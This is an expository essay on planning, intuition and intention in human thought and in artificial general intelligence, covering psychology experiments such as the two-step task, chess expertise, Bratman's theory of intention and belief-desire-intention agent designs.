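# Deliberate planning in human thought and in artificial general intelligence

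## What planning, intuition and intention mean

Planning is choosing what to do by first working out where different sequences of actions would lead. Psychologists study it as a human ability, and since the early years of artificial intelligence (AI), computer scientists have tried to build machines that can do it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A common forecast is that such a system would have to plan, since people do, and would therefore form and carry out plans over days or years. Whether that follows depends on the meanings of several words that people often do not distinguish in ordinary speech.

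### The closed bridge

A commuter drives the same route to work every weekday. At the usual corner she turns towards the river without thinking, and finds the bridge closed. Now she has to think about how to cross. The next bridge is some way north, and the ferry is quicker but sometimes leaves her waiting. She imagines both trips and picks one. She also has a meeting in another city next Thursday. She decided on that a fortnight ago and isn't reconsidering it this morning, but it still affects what she does. She turns down a dinner on Wednesday night, and on Thursday she will have to remember to leave early.

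The commuter's turn at the corner comes from a policy, a rule, usually learned, that maps the present situation directly to an action. When she compares the bridge with the ferry, she is searching, which means generating and evaluating possible action sequences. She also intends to attend Thursday's meeting. An intention is a standing commitment to do something later, which guides further planning and is not readily reconsidered. Some philosophers of action hold that it is a state of mind distinct from both wanting and believing. Search and intention can each occur without the other. The commuter still intends to attend the meeting when she isn't searching, and if a stranger asks her the way to the airport, she will search through routes without intending to go there.

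Intuition is a fast judgement or choice produced by past learning without stepwise search. It covers more than habit. For example, someone may see from a glance at the quay that the ferry will be slow today, without being able to say how they know. Deliberation is slow, stepwise thinking that compares options before a choice. Much deliberation involves hardly any planning, as when someone chooses between two coats and barely looks ahead.

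Researchers define planning in slightly different ways. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) requires only a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal, provided the planner produces it "in the mind" and not by trial and error in the world. According to Arakawa, a planner needs representations of the current situation, the goal, the available actions and their results, some way to evaluate those results, and enough memory of the routes already tried to back out of a dead end.

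The representation of results is the world model, an internal model that predicts what will follow from an action. Suppose the commuter's model predicts that the northern bridge takes 55 minutes, and that the ferry takes 40 minutes on seven mornings in ten and 80 minutes on the other three. The expected time by ferry is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52 minutes, so she takes the ferry. Using a model's predictions to choose in this way is called model-based choice. Another commuter, who had used both routes for years, could reach the same answer by model-free choice, which relies only on learned values or habits. She would remember an average time for each route and take the faster one.

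The difference shows when conditions change. Suppose both commuters learn that half the boats are out of service, so the slow crossing now happens six times in ten. The model-based commuter recalculates (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 64 minutes) and drives north the same morning. The model-free commuter keeps taking the ferry until enough bad mornings have raised her average. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, model-based choice is slow and computationally demanding but can find good actions in new situations, while model-free choice is fast but needs previous experience.

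The effort that planning takes can be estimated with a decision tree, whose nodes are situations and whose branches are actions. With K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K^N sequences of actions. A commuter with three options at each of ten junctions has 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes, and at one second per route she would need more than 16 hours to consider them all. With twenty junctions there are about 3.5 billion routes, and she would need 110 years. A computer that checked a million routes a second would finish those twenty junctions in under an hour, but forty junctions would take it some 385,000 years. A machine a thousand times as fast would get only about six junctions further in the same time.

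Any planner that works on large problems leaves most of the search tree unexamined. It can drop branches that look bad, stop at some depth and estimate how good the position there is, or plan in larger units ("get to the station") and work out the turns later. The estimates usually come from past learning, which in a person means intuition. Planning and intuition therefore work together, because any large search depends on fast judgements about where to look and when to stop.

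### What "planning" can mean in a machine

A neural network is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable parameters. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, writes it as f_θ(x), where x is the input (such as an image or the position in a board game) and θ is the parameters. The network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers these layers produce are called activations. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the error in the output. No engineer writes the resulting rule, and nobody can read it from the parameters at a glance, so it takes experiments to find out whether a network plans internally.

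Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The system acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The resulting policy can be entirely model-free. Some systems also learn a world model, but by Arakawa's definition they plan only if they use it at the time of action. A system that used its model only during training, to practise on simulated experience, would end up with a policy that reacts without planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss a similar proposal about people, in which the model-free system learns from the model-based system's computations as well as from experience, so that planning can turn into habit.

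A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, it produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. In the standard design, every run passes through the same number of layers, so the computation per token is roughly fixed, and a hard problem gets more computation only if the model writes more tokens. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, provides this extra computation and gives the model intermediate results to use in later tokens. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Developers also connect language models to tools and run them in a loop, and call the result an agent. In one method for doing this, ReAct, the model alternates passages of reasoning with actions that change its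 environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) lists ReAct among the milestones between the early symbolic planners and today's agents.

With that much in place, the sentence "the machine plans" turns out to have at least four readings.

On one reading, the machine contains a designed planner, a separate component that engineers wrote to search over possible action sequences. The route-finder in the commuter's car is an everyday example. Geffner classes planners as "solvers", programs that need no training and accept any problem that fits their type of model. However, complete algorithms for solvers take time that grows exponentially, or worse, with the number of variables. He contrasts solvers with "learners", such as neural networks, which are quick once trained but can handle a new problem only if they have been trained on related ones.

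Written planning is planning in text that a language model produces before or between its actions. People can read this text, but it is not known whether it governs what the model then does. Latent planning happens in a network's activations, without a designed planner or a written plan. For example, a network plans latently if it outputs "turn left" because its layers have computed where turning left leads, though an observer would see only the turn.

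Some behaviour only looks planned. Psychologists have long tested planning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Arakawa objects that it is not a proper planning task, because it can be solved without search. Someone who knows the method can make the 127 moves needed for seven discs without error while thinking about something else.

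Outward performance often won't distinguish these cases. Even in people, Kuperwajs and colleagues call planning "inherently unobservable". Researchers mostly infer it by fitting computational models to choices, and some argue that apparently model-based behaviour could come from more sophisticated model-free learning. With machines, researchers can at least look at the activations.

### The argument under test

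The forecast about AGI rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. People do not only react. They also search through imagined futures, settle on plans and hold to them.
2. Searching and holding plans is what lets people handle tasks that are new or long.
3. An AGI must handle tasks that are new or long.
4. So an AGI will form plans and execute them over time.

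The premises are debatable. People may search less than they think. The second premise is also about people, so a machine with far more experience than any human might handle many long tasks with something closer to intuition. Even if all three premises hold, and machines need planning for these tasks as much as people do, the argument has two gaps.

The first distinction is between needing planning and needing a designed planner. Even if an AGI must plan, written or latent planning might be enough. The premises therefore don't show that engineers must build in a search component, though some who accept them draw that conclusion. Whether written or latent planning is enough is an empirical question. We can't settle it by pointing to the K^N explosion, which is as much a problem for a designed planner as for a network.

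The second gap is between being able to plan and acting on one's own plans. The commuter who gave directions to the airport planned a route but did not travel it. Machines can separate the two as well. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) distinguishes two capabilities that many deployed systems combine. One is autonomous goal-directed control, in which the system breaks a goal into parts, checks partial results, revises its plan and decides when to stop. The other is access to an environment in which it can act. A system may have the first without the second, and its goal may come from the user's query. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that uses this kind of separation, in which the predictor has no goals and separate audited code, or people, act on its predictions.

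"Plans of its own" is also ambiguous, and the argument relies on that ambiguity. A system might draw up a plan on request and do nothing more. It might spend weeks carrying out a plan for a goal that somebody else set. Or it might adopt goals that nobody gave it and keep to them as the commuter keeps to her Thursday meeting. The fourth line of the argument is much easier to believe when the goal is assigned than when the system adopts it on its own, but the worry that usually accompanies the forecast is about self-adopted goals.

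### How definitions of AGI bear on it

How much the third premise requires of a machine depends on what counts as an AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, without specifying how the system does them. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" framework, reviewed nine existing definitions and concluded that a good one should concern capabilities and not processes. Its "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, so a system that reached that level by intuition alone would qualify.

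The same paper bears on the second gap, because Morris and colleagues also hold that a system counts as an AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it and it sits idle. Their definition doesn't settle which tasks those are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, gives the framework only partial credit for testability because it sets out requirements for future benchmarks but no set of tests that anyone could run. The choice of tasks matters here because short, familiar ones would require little planning. Morris and colleagues also reviewed Mustafa Suleyman's test for "artificial capable intelligence", in which an AI would have several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. It is hard to see how a system could pass that test without something that at least looks like carrying out a plan.

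Other definitions of AGI include autonomy. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a formal treatment, makes it an axiom that an AGI can pursue high-level goals without being reprogrammed for each task, though the goals in its formula still come from outside the system. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) goes further. It reserves the name for machines that can adapt to as wide a range of problems as a human scientist can, and holds that this requires agency and motives. That definition closes the second gap, but only by stipulation. A system that matched people on every cognitive task but had no motives would need another name, and the definition would not help anyone predict what such systems will do.

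A different approach is to list the faculties that make up general intelligence and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a standard psychometric theory of human abilities and scores AI systems from 0 to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI. Planning, defined as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal", counts for 1% of the score. In the sample task, the AI must plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights link London with each of the other two cities, and the traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored zero for planning, and its GPT-5 (2025) got the full mark.

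The test is small, since three cities can be visited in only six orders, the flights rule out four of them, and the date with the friend rules out one of the remaining two. It also tests only whether a model can devise a plan. Carrying out a plan over days requires memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero on long-term memory storage.

The most developed successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, covers this more fully. It lists ten faculties and puts planning under executive functions, next to setting and maintaining goals. Under memory it includes prospective memory, the ability to remember a planned action when its cue arrives, which the commuter will need on Thursday morning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues expect that a system unable to plan would struggle with long, multi-step tasks, but say that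 empirical work has yet to show this.

Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no position on where planning happens. They score what the whole system accomplishes with its built-in tools, so a network that plans in its activations could earn the same score as one with a search program attached. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. Their framework leaves out a full account of propensities, so even perfect scores on all ten faculties would not show whether a system acts on plans that nobody asked it to make.

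## How far people search ahead before they act

Experimenters can seldom tell from a choice how the person reached it. To test whether people search ahead, experimenters have to create situations where looking ahead and going by past rewards lead to different choices.

### The two-step task

The best-known experiment of this kind is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. On each of 201 trials, the participant first chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and symbol B has the opposite odds. On either screen, the participant then chooses between two options that each have some chance of paying money. The 70:30 odds stay fixed, but the chances of winning money drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

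The informative trials are those where the less likely screen comes up. Suppose a participant picks A, gets the less likely blue screen, and wins. If she learns only from reward, she will be more inclined to pick A again. If she uses a model of the task, she will notice that blue now looks better and that B usually leads to it. Say the win raises her estimate of blue from 0.50 to 0.60, while pink stays at 0.50. Then A is worth 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57, so she should switch to B. Trials where the likely screen comes up can't separate the two strategies, because under both she would repeat her choice after a win and switch after a loss.

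The 17 participants used both model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. But the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model that mixes the two kinds of value, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Participants varied widely, and only 10 of the 17 showed clear signs of model-based choice.

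Many laboratories adopted the task, but its signature has since been challenged from both directions. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that a habit can produce the same signature. One simulated agent learns which first choice tends to be rewarded after each possible outcome of the previous trial, forming rules such as "after a win on blue, choose B". It follows these rules without looking ahead, yet its choices look model-based, even under improved versions of the analysis. A person with enough practice might learn the same rules.

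Akam and colleagues also found that planning doesn't help participants win more often in the original task. With the best settings for each, their model-free agent won on 55.8% of trials and their model-based agent on 55.7%, compared with 50% for an agent that chose at random throughout. The task is therefore a poor guide to how much people plan when planning would help them win more often.

One remedy is to reverse the odds occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. A fixed rule such as "after a win on blue, choose B" then fails, while a planner only has to update her model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an animal version of the task with these reversals.

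The opposite complaint is that the task undercounts planning. According to the review by Kuperwajs and colleagues, Feher da Silva and Hare argued in 2020 that apparently model-free choices may come from people planning with a mistaken idea of the task. For example, someone who believed that the 70:30 odds were shifting might take one surprising trip to blue as a sign that A now leads there and so choose A again, which an observer would attribute to habit.

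The 39% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much people plan. Even a perfect planner looks only two choices ahead in this task, so we can learn very little from it about how far ahead people search.

### Where the search stops

Longer sequences show more about how people limit their search. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), participants moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a known amount, and participants had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves. On half the trials, they had to commit to the whole sequence before moving.

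The participants clearly looked ahead. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices and easily beat a purely habitual model. The fit improved when Huys and colleagues let the search stop early, and improved again when they made it more likely to stop just after a large loss. The final version, which also included a general attraction to boxes that had paid well in the past, predicted 91% of choices. When people came to a large loss while planning, they tended not to consider what came after it.

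Pruning, or dropping a sequence once it reaches a big loss, is often sensible. Three two-way choices give eight possible sequences, and dropping the four that start with a big loss nearly halves the work. For one group in the experiment the loss was 140, and pruning did no harm because an equally good route avoided it. For another group the loss was only 70 and was followed by a gain of 140. People could accept this loss in a short sequence, but when it came deeper in a longer one, they tended to avoid it and missed the gain. Huys and colleagues call this pruning "Pavlovian", meaning that the loss triggers it as a reflex, whether or not it helps. Among people without clinical depression, those with more symptoms of low mood pruned more.

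A planner who stops early still needs some idea of what the rest of the branch is worth. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, develop a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which habit supplies the missing value. For a plan that looks two steps ahead,

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V_habit

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards expected from those two steps, V_habit is the remembered value of the place they lead to, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The commuter might work out how to get across the river and then rely on her general sense of how long the other side takes.

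The scheme also gives a rule for when to stop planning. Habit values are unreliable, but they count for less the further ahead one plans. If V_habit has variance σ², the variance of the whole estimate is γ⁴σ² after two steps and γ⁶σ² after three. When γ is 0.9, it falls from 66% of σ² to 53%. Another step is worth taking only if the extra certainty might improve the choice by enough to justify the time. In simulations, Sezener and colleagues used this rule to reproduce several known patterns, including shallower search under time pressure and a gradual shift from planning to habit with training. These results are evidence that the rule fits people's behaviour, but they don't show that people compute anything like the value of another step.

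People seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave participants 90 puzzles on a phone, with 60 seconds for each. The task was to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by always heading for the nearest gem. In others that leads to a dead end, and the solver has to think up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each player's path, up to the first time the player backed up, with the paths of eight planning programs that differed only in how many gems ahead they looked. For each class of puzzle, the program that best matched people's paths was the one that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required.

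Part of this result is unsurprising, because a program that searches too few gems ahead can't solve the puzzle and so can't match the people who did. The easy puzzles are stronger evidence, because people could have looked far ahead on them and apparently didn't. The analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the puzzles, and they may have been unusually keen. The whole grid was visible throughout, so some players may have seen a good path in the overall layout, as people seem to do in similar route puzzles, instead of working it out gem by gem.

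Brain recordings give more direct evidence of the search. Kuperwajs and colleagues review work on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that normally fire when an animal is at a particular spot. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, these cells fire in sequence along the paths ahead, and the sequence tends to match the route the rat then takes. In people, researchers have detected fast sequences with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. A 2024 preprint by Vikbladh and colleagues adds a slower kind, at around 800 milliseconds per step, which is probably closer to what planning feels like. It is not yet known whether the two kinds serve different functions.

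Some of this activity occurs when a reward arrives or during rest, so people may do part of their planning well before they face the choice. It is harder to show that the activity helps make the choice, since a sequence could match the rat's route only because the rat has already decided.

### Practised players and first-time players

Four-in-a-row is much larger than the usual laboratory puzzle. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to examine them all.

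*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) describes the standard model of how people play the game, which combines search with intuition. The model is based on a heuristic value, a quick score for any position that adds up the useful patterns each side has on the board. Before each move, the model randomly drops some of these patterns from the score, as if the player had overlooked them, and adds some noise.

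The model then searches "best-first", always extending the line of play that currently looks best. Suppose Black is to move and the two leading candidates score 2.3 and 1.8. The model follows the 2.3 move and considers White's replies. One reply lowers the score to 0.3, and since White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, the move is now worth 0.3. The 1.8 move is now the best, so the model extends it next. Along the way, it prunes moves with low scores and never returns to them.

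Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted this model to individual players in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Stronger players searched deeper and overlooked fewer patterns. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, they also seemed better at remembering and reconstructing patterns. So practice improved both the search and the intuition that guides it. Search depth was inferred from the players' moves, so the reliability of these estimates depends on the model.

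The search model clearly leaves out something about how people play. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma also trained neural networks to predict players' moves, using almost 11 million games from a phone app. The best network had no search component, yet it gave the moves people made about a third more probability than the search model did. One of the changes they then tried on the search model closed about a tenth of the gap. This doesn't show that the players weren't searching, because a network trained on millions of games may learn to predict the results of a search without carrying one out.

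All of these players had at least some experience of the game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 1,000 participants and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games were variants of tic-tac-toe, with changes such as a 10-by-10 board, a ban on diagonal wins for one player, or a rule that whoever completes a line loses.

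Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks one step ahead. It scores each legal move as

value = 2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1−ξ)

where n₁ is the length of the line the move would make, n₂ is the length of the line it would deny the opponent (less half a point, since people tend to prefer attack to defence), and ξ is the distance from the centre of the board, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model then picks a move at random, with odds that rise steeply with the score. If four in a line wins, a move that extends the player's own line to three gets 8 points for doing so, and a move that stops the opponent from making three gets about 5.7. Other things being equal, the model will choose the attacking move much more often. Exceptions in the scoring make blocking an immediate win worth 16 and taking one worth 32.

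To judge a whole game, the Intuitive Gamer simulates about six games from start to finish and tallies the results. Collins and colleagues compared its estimates with those of 238 people, who read the rules and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw before playing. The model explained 81% of the variation between games in people's estimates (R² = 0.81), close to the maximum of about 82% that any model could have explained given the noise in the estimates. A model that searches around five moves deep, with a more elaborate scoring rule, explained 65%. Monte Carlo tree search, an AI method that simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, explained 60%. Changing only the Intuitive Gamer's search depth also made the fit worse.

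Those figures are about how people judge a game's fairness, and people could play differently from how they judge. Collins and colleagues therefore had 302 people play each other, once per game, and analysed 9,892 moves. The one-step model gave people's actual moves about two-thirds more probability than the deeper model did, and it accounted for more than half the moves of 243 of the 302 players. Late in a game, when fewer squares were left, deeper models did about as well. The one-step model did worse on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on some of the stranger games, including ones where completing a line loses.

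In these games, including four-in-a-row, beginners looked one step ahead and searched deeper with practice. This is close to the reverse of a familiar view of skill, defended by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that beginners reason things out and experts just see what to do.

It also counts against the second premise of the argument, that people can handle new tasks because they search. When given a new game, people mostly relied on rules of thumb that apply to any game of that kind. Their estimates still tracked the result of perfect play fairly well (R² 0.62) across the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could work out that result.

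There are two reasons to be cautious about generalizing these findings. The games were new, but they belonged to a family that almost everyone knows from childhood, so the players may have learned their rules of thumb from similar games. Collins and colleagues say they don't know how far the findings extend to chess or other kinds of game. The players also had little at stake, with a bonus of 50 cents for a win.

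"Flat" thinking can still involve simulation. A person who imagines six games through to the end follows long sequences of actions, although she doesn't compare them branch by branch. Her one-step choice of a move is about the least that could count as planning under the definition used here. Her judgement of whether the game is fair involves much more looking ahead, but it isn't a choice of action.

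### The dispute about chess

Researchers have argued about the roles of search and pattern recognition in chess for about eighty years. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move, and found that stronger and weaker players searched in much the same way. But when he asked players to reconstruct positions they had just seen, the stronger ones put more pieces in the right place. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions as a control, and found that players reconstructed real positions better. They proposed that players store positions as "chunks", small familiar groups of pieces.

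Later versions of the theory link each chunk to typical moves, so that a good move comes to mind as soon as the player recognises the pattern. On this view, masters play better mainly because they recognise more patterns. The memory experiments support the claim about recognition, but they don't show how players choose their moves. The theory's evidence for that was de Groot's finding that masters search no deeper than weaker players.

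That finding hasn't held up well. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, think it most likely came from his use of a single, relatively simple position. Studies with other positions found that better players search deeper, at least where the position calls for it. In one of them, a grandmaster looked 20 moves ahead for each side. Average depths are lower and vary widely between studies. Eluchans and colleagues cite older work that found averages between 3.6 and 5.4 moves for top players, and another study that found an average of 13.8 for grandmasters.

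Another way to test whether experts depend on search is to make searching harder and compare the effect on strong and weak players. If masters rely on recognition, which is fast, then hurrying them should harm them less than it harms weaker players. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that in some experiments, both time pressure and having to count backwards while choosing a move hurt experts more than novices. This counts against the theory that masters rely on recognition alone. It doesn't prove that depth of search is what makes an expert, because a hurried master may also have less time to take in the position, and because experts' moves have more room to get worse than novices' do.

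In 2012, Moxley and colleagues gave tournament players tactical problems with a clear best move. They used chess software to score both the first move a player mentioned and the move the player chose after thinking. Experts and weaker players both improved with deliberation, on both easy and hard problems, so even experts' skill doesn't depend only on their first idea. But calculation ought to help most when there is one clear best move, and the benefit might be smaller in quieter positions. The results also don't establish that experts are better because they deliberate better, since that depends on how much of their lead they already had with the first move.

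The recognition side can fairly claim that experts see more in a position, and the search side that experts also calculate, and play worse when they can't. Campitelli and colleagues describe a proposal that combines the two claims. The player imagines a move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, uses them to come up with the next move, and repeats the process. A player with more chunks could then search deeper for the same effort, and it would make little sense to ask whether the player's skill came from search or recognition. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention another compromise, in which search explains the improvement from novice to expert and pattern recognition explains the improvement from expert to grandmaster. No model yet describes how people plan chess moves step by step, although one exists for four-in-a-row.

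Stronger players also seem to be better at judging when searching ahead will help. A study of 12.5 million online games, described in the review by Kuperwajs and colleagues, used a chess program to estimate how much a player would gain from searching in each position. Players spent more time on positions where searching helped more, and the effect was larger in stronger players.

### Whether there are two systems at all

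Many psychologists go beyond distinguishing intuition from deliberation and treat them as two systems in the mind. The standard illustration is a short problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. On the dual-process account, a fast system produces the first answer and a slow one has to correct it. Campitelli and colleagues gave this and two similar problems to 25 strong chess players, who got 69% right, and to 25 psychology students, who got 25%.

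Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich gave the best-known defence of this account in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They conceded that the contrasts listed in earlier work, such as fast versus slow and unconscious versus conscious, are typical but don't hold in every case. They defined deliberate thinking as thinking that uses working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and that lets people imagine situations without confusing them with the real one. Intuitive processes run on their own and don't need working memory. By this definition, planning is clearly deliberate.

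David Melnikoff and John Bargh replied in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that there is no good evidence for dividing mental processes into two types. A process may be conscious or not, intended or not, controllable or not, and efficient or not, and these features don't reliably go together. The theory holds only if most processes fall into two of the sixteen possible combinations. The commuter's turn towards the river is effortless and she hardly notices it, but she means to drive to work, and she could stop.

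Wim De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), disputed the assumption that people can reach some correct answers only by deliberating. In experiments where people must answer at once while holding something else in memory, many of those who solve problems like the bat and ball get them right on the first try. He proposes that people have several intuitions at once, some logically sound, and start to deliberate when rival intuitions are about equally strong.

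The planning experiments lend some support to the critics. If the brain sequences that run at 40 milliseconds a step are a form of planning, then some planning is stepwise and very fast. The pruning in Huys's experiment is a reflex, but it operates inside a deliberate search. Daw and colleagues scanned their participants' brains and expected one signal in the ventral striatum to follow only model-free values. They found that it reflected model-free and model-based values, in about the same proportions as the person's choices did, and took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner. According to *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, recent findings favour the view that the two kinds of learning interact while people learn, not only when they choose.

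These disputes only partly overlap. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* points out that researchers have studied one set of behaviours to investigate model-based and model-free learning, and another to investigate controlled and automatic thinking. Someone could reject dual systems altogether and still accept that people sometimes work out where their actions would lead.

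The first premise needs only that last point, which has good evidence behind it. People search through imagined futures, but the search is usually short and covers few branches. Learned judgements guide it, and it goes deeper when the problem demands it or when the person knows the field well. The premise suggests more than this to most readers, who may picture a mind that maps out the possibilities in every unfamiliar situation.

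The premise is also that people settle on plans and keep to them, which these experiments did not test. A grandmaster who looks 20 moves ahead is still thinking about the position on the board. The commuter decided on her Thursday meeting two weeks ago, but none of these tasks required anyone to remember a plan until the next day.

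## How people hold a plan and carry it out

The commuter could have left Thursday open. That morning she would have known more about her workload and the trains, so it isn't obvious what she gained by deciding two weeks earlier. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known answer in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). His theory treats intentions as parts of larger, usually unfinished plans.

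### Why decide in advance

An agent with unlimited computing power might work out the best action afresh at every moment, and would have little need to decide in advance. A real agent needs time to think, so if it tried this, the facts would often change before it finished. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that both AI and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, had neglected this problem. Most planning programs of the time were designed as if the world stood still while they planned, and decision theorists started from a ready-made list of options.

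Once the commuter has decided to attend the meeting, she has the definite problem of how to get there and needn't consider other ways to spend Thursday afternoon. She can also take her attendance for granted when she makes further arrangements, such as lunch with a friend in the other city. The friend benefits too. Bratman holds in *Rational Planning Agency* that plans help people organise their lives socially as well as over time.

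Plans can do this only if they meet certain standards. They should be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. They should also be fairly stable, since someone who reopens every decision each morning gets no benefit from having made it. But they can and usually should be incomplete. Bratman and colleagues give the example of a person who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and then buy a book. Her plans conflict only if she has already decided to pay for the book in cash, so she does better to leave that open. She must still fill in the missing steps before it is too late to act on them. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman regards these standards as demands of rationality, and someone who ignores them is bad at working out what to do.

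### When to reopen a decision

A plan made two weeks ahead rests partly on guesses, so the planner must sometimes reconsider it. Bratman and colleagues sketched a machine that would do this in a controlled way. A quick filter throws out any option that conflicts with existing plans, for example because the machine would have to be in two places at once. An override specifies the conditions under which the machine considers a conflicting option anyway. The filter may make mistakes, but it has to take much less computation than the deliberation it prevents.

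One example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a dead screen and brings a replacement tube. If she finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering her plan is clearly worthwhile, because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a new tube. If she finds instead that the old tube is repairable, she might weigh the options and conclude that repair is slightly better. But that small benefit wouldn't justify the time she spent deliberating, so she would have done better to fit the new tube as planned.

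No designer can eliminate such errors, because a robot would have to know the result of reconsidering before it decided whether to reconsider. The designer can only choose a rule that does well on average. Suppose a comparison takes Rosie 10 minutes, and one time in five it reveals a way to save 30 minutes. The average saving is 6 minutes, less than the comparison takes, so she should ignore discoveries of that kind, even though she will miss some good ones. If the possible saving were 90 minutes, the average would be 18, and she should make the comparison.

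It is less clear that people should judge their own steadfastness this way. In a separate paper on the stability of intention, Bratman favoured a more restricted standard for reflective human planners but conjectured that an unrestricted appeal to consequences might suit the design of an artificial planner.

### The belief-desire-intention design

Bratman and colleagues left their machine as a block diagram. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described working software built on the same idea. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps three stores of data. Its "beliefs" record the likely state of its surroundings, its "desires" are objectives, which may conflict, and its "intentions" are the courses of action it has currently selected. The agent repeats this cycle:

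1. It reads a queue of recent events and generates options.
2. It deliberates, which means selecting some of the options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a single action now, it performs that action.
5. It adds any new outside events to the queue.
6. It deletes desires it has achieved and intentions it has fulfilled.
7. It deletes desires and intentions that have become impossible.

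Rao and Georgeff let the user choose the rules for when an agent gives up an intention, and these rules determine how stubborn the agent is. A "blindly committed" commuter would refuse to believe that Thursday's meeting was off and would set out anyway. A "single-minded" one would accept the news and stay at home. An "open-minded" one would do the same, but would also stay at home if the meeting was still on and she no longer wanted what she had hoped to get from it.

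The cycle is not practical in this general form because no program can be sure of completing the reasoning it requires. The working version relies on a library of plans that people write in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a body of actions and subgoals, and a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan. When the agent reaches a subgoal, it looks for another plan that achieves it and places that plan on top of the current one. The agent therefore fills in the details during execution, much as Bratman recommends.

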